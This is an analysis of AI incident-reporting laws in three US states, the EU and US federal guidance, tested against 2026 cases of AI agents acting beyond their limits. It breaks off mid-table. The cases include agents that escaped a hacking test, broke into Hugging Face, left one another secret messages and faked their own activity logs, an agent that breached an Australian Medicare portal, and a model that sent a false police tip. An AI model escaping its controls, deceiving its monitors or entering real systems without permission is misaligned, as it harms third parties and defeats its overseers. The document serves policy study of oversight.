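California has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain incidents since 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. Their deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, but most of the duties apply only after a death, an injury or catastrophic damage. The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm and allows much larger fines, though lawyers disagree about whether it covers hacking by an AI agent. US federal agencies have so far issued only voluntary guidance.

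### Three state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 also apply to developers of frontier models. All three laws place heavier duties on large developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

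| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

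In California the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. SB 53 doesn't define discovery, so a developer that is still investigating could argue that it hasn't discovered anything yet. In Illinois the period starts when the developer learns facts that establish a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), which is close to the trigger in CIRCIA. If a developer learned at 9 am on Monday 1 March 2027 that its agent had caused a reportable injury, its report to Illinois would be due by 9 am on Thursday, and its report to California on 16 March.

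New York's trigger for the reporting deadline changed during drafting. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) described a deadline of 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. As the SEC's rule shows, a determination can come much later than a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The legislature has since replaced the whole article of the law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they give the Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

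California and Illinois set a shorter deadline for emergencies, giving developers 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority about an incident that could soon kill or seriously injure someone. But California's rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents, and most of those involve an injury or worse by definition. The rule is therefore better suited to preventing further injuries than the first one. If a developer learned that its agent had taken over a hospital's equipment but had not yet hurt anyone, the 24-hour duty would probably not apply, despite the urgent danger, unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

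The reports are short. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, lists the same four items for New York. In California, a developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to, whereas CIRCIA and NIS2 require updates.

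The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a developer just over the $500 million threshold for counting as large, and far less for the leading ones. New York's penalties were ten times as high, at $10 million and $30 million, until the 2026 amendments cut them (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois has the same penalties as New York and will require outside audits starting in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. In California, developers below the $500 million threshold must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for them if they fail to.

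SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests, but it does not stop the attorney general, who enforces the law, from using a report against the company that sent it. The law also bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks if they tell the attorney general about a violation or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The state could therefore learn of an incident that a company had decided not to report.

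### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three state laws require reports only of a "critical safety incident". Fischer and Presta describe the three definitions as essentially the same. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists four categories for Illinois, which closely match California's. The table follows the California text.

| Event | What else the definition requires |
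|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authority | A death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Resulting harm |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | A death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring | Evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception |

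A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. If a thief took the weights, or an agent copied its own weights to a rented server, the developer would not have to report it until the copy had led to an injury. By then the developer might have no way of knowing what the copy had done. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly broader definition, which includes theft of weights that leads to property damage, but the reporting requirement does not use it.

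A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An agent that escapes and hacks another company fits two of these descriptions, but it would still have to cause harm on that scale. A fall in the victim's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

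The damage must also come from a single incident. If copies of an agent did $10 million of damage to each of 101 companies, the total would be $1.01 billion, but the developer could argue that these were 101 separate incidents.

Loss of control has no such minimum, so one injured person is enough. But agents mostly act on computers, where they can do a great deal of damage without physically injuring anyone.

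Deception is the only category that requires no harm, but it still requires evidence that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The developer is the first to judge whether its model's behavior makes an event with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage more likely. Reasonable people could disagree about that for almost any incident.

### Why escaped agents have not clearly qualified

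In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of the summer's other breakouts triggered the law either. At the end of November Fischer and Presta wrote that no breakout had clearly met the law's definition of a reportable incident.

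This is clear for three of the four categories, because nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion.

It is less clear whether the deception category applies. The law's exclusion covers only deception, and only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, whereas OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it explains the result by saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. METR, a non-profit research group that investigated the incident, later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like a deceptive technique for subverting a developer's monitoring.

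METR published its findings in late August, after the hearing, so the official could not have taken them into account when answering. The Office of Emergency Services has since told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't settle whether this incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. It seems reasonable to argue that it did, because hundreds of agents jointly attacked another company, but one could also argue that it didn't, because they were looking for the answers to a test and did limited damage. A cautious lawyer has little reason to recommend a report when the trigger is this open to argument.

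An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have made a report more likely. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. These included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and the escape of its weights. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face hack. He is probably right, though OpenAI could have disputed how much the risk had increased.

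Newsom's office says that SB 53 is designed to allow updates as threats change. The law requires an annual review, starting by 1 January 2027, but only of its definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The review does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

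California can also sue developers, as it did on 16 November, when it alleged that OpenAI had misled the public about how unsafe its products are. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), the attorney general called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices. A lawsuit filed months after an attack may deter poor security, but it comes too late to warn other companies while the agent is still active.

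### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws.

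The EU AI Act doesn't define "undue delay" in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its deadlines depend on the kind of incident the model led to.

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
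| A serious cybersecurity breach, including model weights leaving the developer's control | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days after that, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices.

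A death has a longer reporting deadline than a cybersecurity breach, which makes more sense if the deadlines reflect how quickly harm can spread as well as how severe it is. A model copied in a breach can be running on other machines within hours, while a report of a single death may mainly help officials understand what went wrong.

The Code explicitly covers cases where a model copies out its own weights. If an agent copied its weights to a rented server and hurt nobody, a developer that had signed the Code would have five days to report this to the AI Office. The developer would not have to report it to California unless the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk.

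The reporting period may still start late. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, so a period that starts when the developer learns its model was involved would not have begun when Hugging Face noticed the attack. To shorten this delay, the Code has signatories monitor media reports, research and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents.

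The AI Act's penalties are much larger than those in the state laws. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

### Is hacking by an agent a "serious incident"?

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This list does not include cybersecurity breaches, so Fischer and Presta think the Hugging Face hack arguably falls outside the definition.

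Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. It is unclear whether "cybersecurity breach" covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. However, the agents broke through OpenAI's own controls before they reached Hugging Face, so the developer's systems were breached under either reading.

On the text of the Act alone, the case against a duty to report seems slightly stronger, at least for a hack that exposes no personal data. If an agent did take personal data, the developer would find it harder to deny a breach of fundamental rights, since EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. Signatories of the Code, such as OpenAI, also have a weaker argument that cybersecurity breaches don't count, because they have accepted a five-day deadline for reporting them.

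A second dispute is whether the Act covers the companies' internal tests. It does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts those tests, as The Next Web reported in October in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and it is hard to describe an attack on another company's live servers as confined to a laboratory, even if nobody planned that part of the test. At least one of the models also appears to have been on the market already, since OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol alongside "an even more capable pre-release model".

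OpenAI did report the hack to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and began looking into the incident. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to Reuters' summary of a 4 December Bloomberg report. The Commission may then have to take a position on both disputes. If it fined a company for a late or incomplete report, the company could ask the EU's courts to decide what "serious incident" means.

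China's 2023 rules on generative AI require service providers to remove unlawful content, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Providers must also report misuse by users, according to the Future of Life Institute. These duties mainly concern illegal content and misuse by people, so they would not obviously cover an agent that broke into a server on its own.

### Federal guidance on control incidents

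In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance that avoids the main weakness of the state definitions. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It calls such systems "super intelligence", the current administration's term.

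In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that it was not instructed to take and that break its operator's limits, even if they harm no one. These limits may restrict the task or ensure human oversight, and they can be explicit or implicit. Implicit limits matter because an operator can't list everything an agent should not do. An agent that goes outside its task in a way the operator didn't list has still broken an implicit limit.

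"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a hacker hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the guidance treats the action as instructed, so it isn't the primary cause of a control incident. This distinguishes a model that someone has misused from one that has crossed a boundary on its own. However, a company may not know at first which has happened, so if a deadline applied only to uninstructed actions, the company could end up investigating the cause before reporting anything.

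Control incidents can happen without hacking. The guidance's examples include unauthorised financial transactions, messages to outsiders and the movement of physical machinery. Hoefer describes what seems to be a control incident, in which an Anthropic model could not load a practice copy of a US visa form, found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete applications. No state law would have required a report.

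Under the guidance, an event is a near miss only if it created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. It would probably be a near miss if an agent obtained a password for a system outside its test but lost its network connection before it could log in.

The last three of the ten practices call on companies to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer writes that the guidance creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. It also advises companies to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them, which would be useful to a hosting company that had traced an attack to a particular model. The practices are voluntary, so they impose no binding deadline.

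The agencies are still working out some of the details a mandatory system would need. The guidance leaves a common scale for incident severity to future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces a report on a May workshop, lists subjects that need more work, including information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users.

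### The White House demand and proposals for new laws

Shortly before the guidance appeared, and after Anthropic had disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. This was more than the agencies demanded. The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

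The demand to report "immediately" sets a shorter deadline than any of the state laws, but no statute requires companies to comply. Hoefer's account mentions no penalty, and it is unclear what a company would have to know before it had to report. A developer that depends on government contracts or goodwill may comply anyway. The reporting process could supply the missing details of what triggers a report and who receives it, but only Congress can create a general legal duty with fines for ignoring it.

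Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. The bill would give developers seven days from discovery to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would have 48 hours to pass the most serious reports to leaders and committee chairs in Congress.

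Because the bill covers dangerous capabilities, it could require a report before any incident had happened. Its scope in practice would depend on thresholds that the Commerce Department would set after consulting developers and other experts. The department could adjust these thresholds more easily than Congress could amend a statute, much as California's health department can change its list of diseases, but developers would have considerable influence over them. The bill had not become law by the end of November. A separate Senate proposal, which Merken and Scarcella describe, would let the Commerce Secretary ask companies for evidence that they are taking reasonable precautions. These requests could reveal weak safeguards before an incident, but they would not oblige companies to report incidents.

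OpenAI published a request to Congress on 9 September. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the company's proposals, which include clear rules on incident reporting and "prompt written notice" when a model circumvents security controls. This trigger would have covered the escape that led to the Hugging Face hack, because it depends on what the model did, not on whether anyone was hurt. The rule would still need to define "prompt" as a number of hours. Stanciuc cautions that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and that OpenAI could afford rules on testing and outside assessment more easily than a smaller rival could. That concern applies less to written notices, which cost little to send.

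Information Age reported in November that Australia is also considering stricter rules after an OpenAI agent breached a government portal for Medicare statistics (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

### The case for reporting near misses

According to Hoefer, the AI governance think tank GovAI recommends in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that incident reporting systems cover near misses and encourage early, candid reports. Hoefer's own argument for covering near misses is that an accident shows what failed once, while a collection of near misses can show what repeatedly almost fails, which safeguards catch it, and which alarming events rarely lead to harm.

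Requiring developers to report near misses as well as harm could help an authority find out sooner whether a safeguard works. Suppose that agents get past one of their controls 200 times a year across all developers and that one in 100 of these cases causes reportable harm. If developers had to report only harm, the authority would receive an average of two reports a year. A new safeguard that halved the problem would reduce the average to one, but a change that small could easily be chance, so it might take many years to find out whether the safeguard worked. If developers also reported near misses, the authority would see a fall from about 200 cases a year to about 100, which would be hard to explain by chance.

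Near misses also reveal problems while they are still easy to fix, but under the state laws' definition, officials would usually receive their first report after an injury.

The main difficulty is deciding which incidents developers should not have to report. They test agents constantly, and an agent that tries to get past an access control and gives up has arguably presented a foreseeable risk. If every such attempt required a report within 72 hours, the authority would have the same problem as investigators who receive millions of SARs. Periodic summaries would suit most near misses better, with a short deadline only for those that suggest an immediate danger to others. California's SB 53 is a possible model. It requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

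The other difficulty is getting companies to report candidly, since a prosecutor or plaintiff could use a frank report against them. SB 53 does little to prevent this. GovAI's two recommendations therefore depend on each other, because few companies would voluntarily report near misses without better protection.

### Whom these laws bind

The reporting deadlines in these laws and proposals all apply to companies because they develop or offer AI models. None applies to a company because it rents a server to an AI agent or transfers the agent's money.

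| Law, proposal or guidance | Who must or should report | When it would apply to a cloud or payment firm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | If the firm develops such a model itself |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | If the firm provides such a model itself |
| China's 2023 rules | Providers of generative AI services | If the firm offers such a service |
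| AI Incident Reporting Act (not passed) | Developers of models the Commerce Department selects | If the firm develops such a model |
| Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA (voluntary) | Organisations that train or test advanced agents, and possibly those that deploy them | If the firm does so itself |

Some of the largest cloud providers, such as Google, also develop frontier models. But SB 53 requires a developer to report only incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". If Google's cloud business hosted a rogue agent that ran on another company's model, the law would not require Google to report it. The model's developer might have to, but it probably wouldn't know about the agent if someone had downloaded the model and was running it on a rented server.

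The state laws also don't cover agents that run on smaller models. If an agent whose model took less than 10^26 operations to train injured someone, these laws would not require anyone to report it, although SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report such incidents.

A cloud or payment firm can still choose to report. California's portal accepts confidential reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The Office of Emergency Services must review a developer's report but does not have to review one from the public. The reporter must also explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A hosting company that saw only a customer's traffic and bills would find this hard, because it often wouldn't know which model the agent was using, let alone whether the agent had deceived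 the model's developer.

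## How fast the AI agent incidents of 2026 were reported

In 2026 the leading AI developers disclosed incidents in which their agents acted on other organisations' computer systems without permission. The table gives the main dates for five of them. In the three cases with the most complete dates, the developer took up to 72 days to detect what its agent had done. It then told the affected organisation the same day in one case, nine days later in another and at least 29 days later in the third.

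| Incident | Event | Developer detects it | Victim hears from developer | Government hears | Public hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | EU AI Office, date unclear | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | The victim is a government agency; the prime minister's office hears nine days after it does | By 24 September |
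| Google's Gemini enters three companies' websites | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By 19 September |
| Anthropic's model submits US visa forms | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 8 October (State Department) | 9 October |
| Anthropic's model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | White House, by 9 October | 9 October |

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. In the Medicare, visa and Philadelphia cases, the developer noticed first and the victim learned of it from the developer. It is unclear whether Google or the outside laboratory running its test was first to notice what Gemini had done.

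### Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report on the attack has the most detailed timeline of the five. The agents had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and expected to find the test answers at Hugging Face.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 May | During a training run, an agent uses a Hugging Face user's publicly exposed credentials to look for a file |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet when it should not |
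| 27 June | Monitoring software raises an alert; staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents in the tests reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
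| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had detected an attack by autonomous AI agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but neither company seems to have realised then that the agents were OpenAI's. They worked it out on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face also said that its own investigation had turned up the name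 of an OpenAI server.

An authority that received reports from both companies might have found the link sooner. If OpenAI had reported the takeover of its internal server on 5 July, it would have been an obvious company for the authority to call on 16 July, four days before the two firms found the link themselves.

The detection lag was nine days, from the first break-in at Hugging Face on 11 July to 20 July. But one team at OpenAI had noticed forbidden internet use in late May, about eight weeks before the company understood what its agents had done to Hugging Face. OpenAI says that in early July its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication with one another, and it accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes a failure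 to act on several warnings. A law whose reporting deadline runs from when "the developer" becomes aware would have to specify whether one team's knowledge is enough.

Outsiders have checked only part of this chronology. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July. The dates of the earlier warnings and of OpenAI's discovery on 20 July come mainly from OpenAI's own account.

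### The Medicare statistics portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the event to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States.

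OpenAI found the incident by looking back through billions of agent runs. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, so detection took at most 54 days. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days after detecting the incident.

OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 am to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it until a routine check at 2.12 pm the following day. After the weekend, staff began testing whether the weakness it described was real, and they confirmed it on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

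A better choice of recipient or a clearer message might have shortened those nine days, but a deadline for OpenAI would not have. The email was about a "security vulnerability", the phrase an outside researcher would use to report a flaw, and the agency's staff checked the flaw first. They might have moved faster if the email had reported a break-in by an AI agent. California's rules on urgent diseases avoid the problem of an unread inbox by requiring doctors to report by telephone.

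OpenAI has apologised and said that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. The investigation was useful to the agency because it allowed OpenAI to report that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or of a lasting foothold. But OpenAI could have told the agency on 12 August that an AI agent had used a weakness in the agency's portal, and sent the rest later. Instead, the agency went another four weeks without knowing about a weakness that others could also have found.

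The Australian government objected mainly to the delay in disclosure. Prime Minister Albanese said he was extremely concerned and that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). He described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). Hollingworth's headline adds that the agent may have compromised three other government systems. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review.

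According to the documents, government staff also feared that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. If a company reports to an agency and to the public on the same day, the agency has no time to close the weakness first. This is a reason to set separate deadlines for reporting to the agency and to the public.

### Gemini and the three companies

In May an outside security firm, Irregular, was testing Gemini's hacking ability when the model got into the websites of three real companies. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) attributes this to an apparent error in the firm's test setup and reports that Gemini took no information. The public heard about it four months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* approached Google.

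Google stayed silent about the episode because it did not regard it as misalignment, meaning a model pursuing something its developer did not intend. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which summarises press reports, says that according to Google, Gemini mistook the websites for part of the exercise and stopped in all three cases. Google called it "mistaken identity", and Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said the model had acted appropriately.

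That may be a fair description of the model, but it is a poor reason not to disclose, because it makes no difference to the three companies whether Gemini broke in by mistake or on purpose. The argument does matter for drafting a trigger. The federal definition of a control incident requires an action that nobody instructed, and Google could say that the testers had told Gemini to break into things. The better reading seems to be that the instruction was implicitly limited to the practice targets. A trigger that applied whenever an agent entered a real system without the system owner's permission would avoid the dispute.

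Google also had examples to follow. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and Anthropic reported similar incidents in its own tests on 30 July. Sabin (2026) writes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that by September, Google was one of the few leading developers that had not disclosed such a lapse.

Google's own delay is hard to establish. Fischer and Presta put it at nearly two months, but the public learned of the May incidents by 19 September, at least 111 days after they happened. Their figure makes sense only if Google found out in late July or if they counted from some other event.

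### The visa forms and the false tip

Anthropic disclosed both of its incidents in the same week of October. In the first, a model sent the State Department real visa applications instead of filling in practice ones, once in May and 19 times in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the problem in late September and told the department on Thursday 8 October. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

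ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that, in the second incident, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip through a form on the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders at 11.27 pm on 18 July, claiming to have seen someone matching a description near the scene. The model had been inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in or making purchases, but not submitting forms. The tip ended up in spam and never reached a detective. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

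The police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was 81 days, closer to three months, and Anthropic did not notice the incident for the first 72. The police had no reason to separate detection from reporting, because they did not know about the incident during either period. The distinction matters to legislators because a notification deadline could have affected only the last nine days.

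Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) came out on 9 October, two days after the notice to the police and one day after the notice to the State Department. In it, Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the hacking incidents it had disclosed earlier. Anthropic does not name most of the organisations, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

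But the White House task force told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the public as well as with the organisations involved, and warned all developers that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". Full transparency conflicts with a victim's wish to stay anonymous unless the developer publishes what happened without naming the victim, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

### Detection lag and reporting delay

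The next table shows separately how long a developer took to notice an incident and how long it then took to tell the victim. For the visa forms, the table treats "late September" as 21 to 30 September.

| Incident | Detection lag | Reporting delay | Event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | 83 days |
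| Gemini | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear (111 to 141 days to publication) |
| Visa form, May | 113 to 152 days | 8 to 17 days | 130 to 160 days |
| Visa forms, August | 21 to 60 days | 8 to 17 days | 38 to 68 days |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |

Detecting the incidents took longer than reporting them wherever the dates are good enough to compare the two. The possible exception is the Medicare case, where OpenAI may have found the breach some time before recording it. Detection also usually took longer than reporting in the disease outbreaks that Bochner and colleagues studied, but the median detection time there was six days.

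A rule that gave developers 24 hours to tell the victim would have brought the Australian Medicare notice forward by 28 days, a third of the total delay. It would have brought the Philadelphia notice forward by eight days and made no difference to the timing of the Hugging Face notice. Detecting each incident within a week would have saved more time, including 65 days in Philadelphia and up to 47 in the Medicare case.

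These lags also affect how long developers need to keep records. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs. A developer that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost the record of the May visa application by the end of August, about three weeks before the earliest date on which Anthropic may have discovered the incident.

### The Hugging Face attack under six sets of rules

The middle column below applies each set of rules as written, or as CISA proposed it in the case of CIRCIA. The last column shows when OpenAI's report would have been due if the rules had covered the attack and the deadline had run from Monday 20 July. Hugging Face knew of the attack by 16 July, so its deadlines run from that date.

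| Rules | Who would have had a duty, and by when | Deadline if OpenAI had been covered |
|---|---|---|
| California's rules for urgent diseases | Nobody | 20 July, by telephone |
| NIS2 | Hugging Face, if it counts as a cloud provider in the EU: early warning by 17 July, notification by 19 July | 21 July, then 23 July |
| CIRCIA (proposed) | Hugging Face, if it is a covered entity: 19 July. Perhaps OpenAI, for the takeover of its own server: 8 July | 23 July |
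| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Probably nobody | 23 July |
| SEC rule | Nobody, since neither company was listed | 24 July, if OpenAI had judged the attack material on 20 July |
| SB 53 | Nobody, in the state's view | 4 August |

OpenAI told Hugging Face, the victim, on 20 July and the public on 21 July, faster than most of these deadlines would have required. However, neither disclosure was a report to an authority, and it is unclear when OpenAI reported to the EU's AI Office.

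On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server, which had also stopped working. CIRCIA's reporting rule was not in force. If it had been, and if this was a substantial cyber incident, OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours, by the 8 July deadline shown in the table. Agents in the resumed tests reached the internet that same day. OpenAI could have argued that the server only supported research, or that its own agents had not acted "without lawful authority". But a duty to report a developer's loss of control over its own machines could have given someone outside the company a reason to ask questions before the attack on Hugging Face.

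Under a standard as low as California's for unusual diseases, OpenAI might have had to report what its team saw around 26 May, about six weeks before 8 July. It's less certain that OpenAI would have done so, because the staff who investigated the 27 June alert concluded that the test could continue, and people who see no danger won't think they have anything to report.

Under NIS2, Hugging Face would have had to state in its early warning whether it suspected a malicious act. On 16 July it had good reason to suspect one. Later that month Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The company's first answer would have been reasonable, but it would have needed correcting, which is the purpose of the later reports.

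### The Medicare breach under the same rules

None of the six sets of rules would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, because the victim was an Australian agency, nobody was hurt and, as far as OpenAI's disclosures show, the agent did not damage OpenAI's own systems. The table applies each set of rules as if it had covered the breach, and starts the clock on Wednesday 12 August, by which time OpenAI had certainly recorded it.

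| Rules | Why no duty arose for OpenAI | Deadline if OpenAI had been covered | Days by which the 10 September email would have missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
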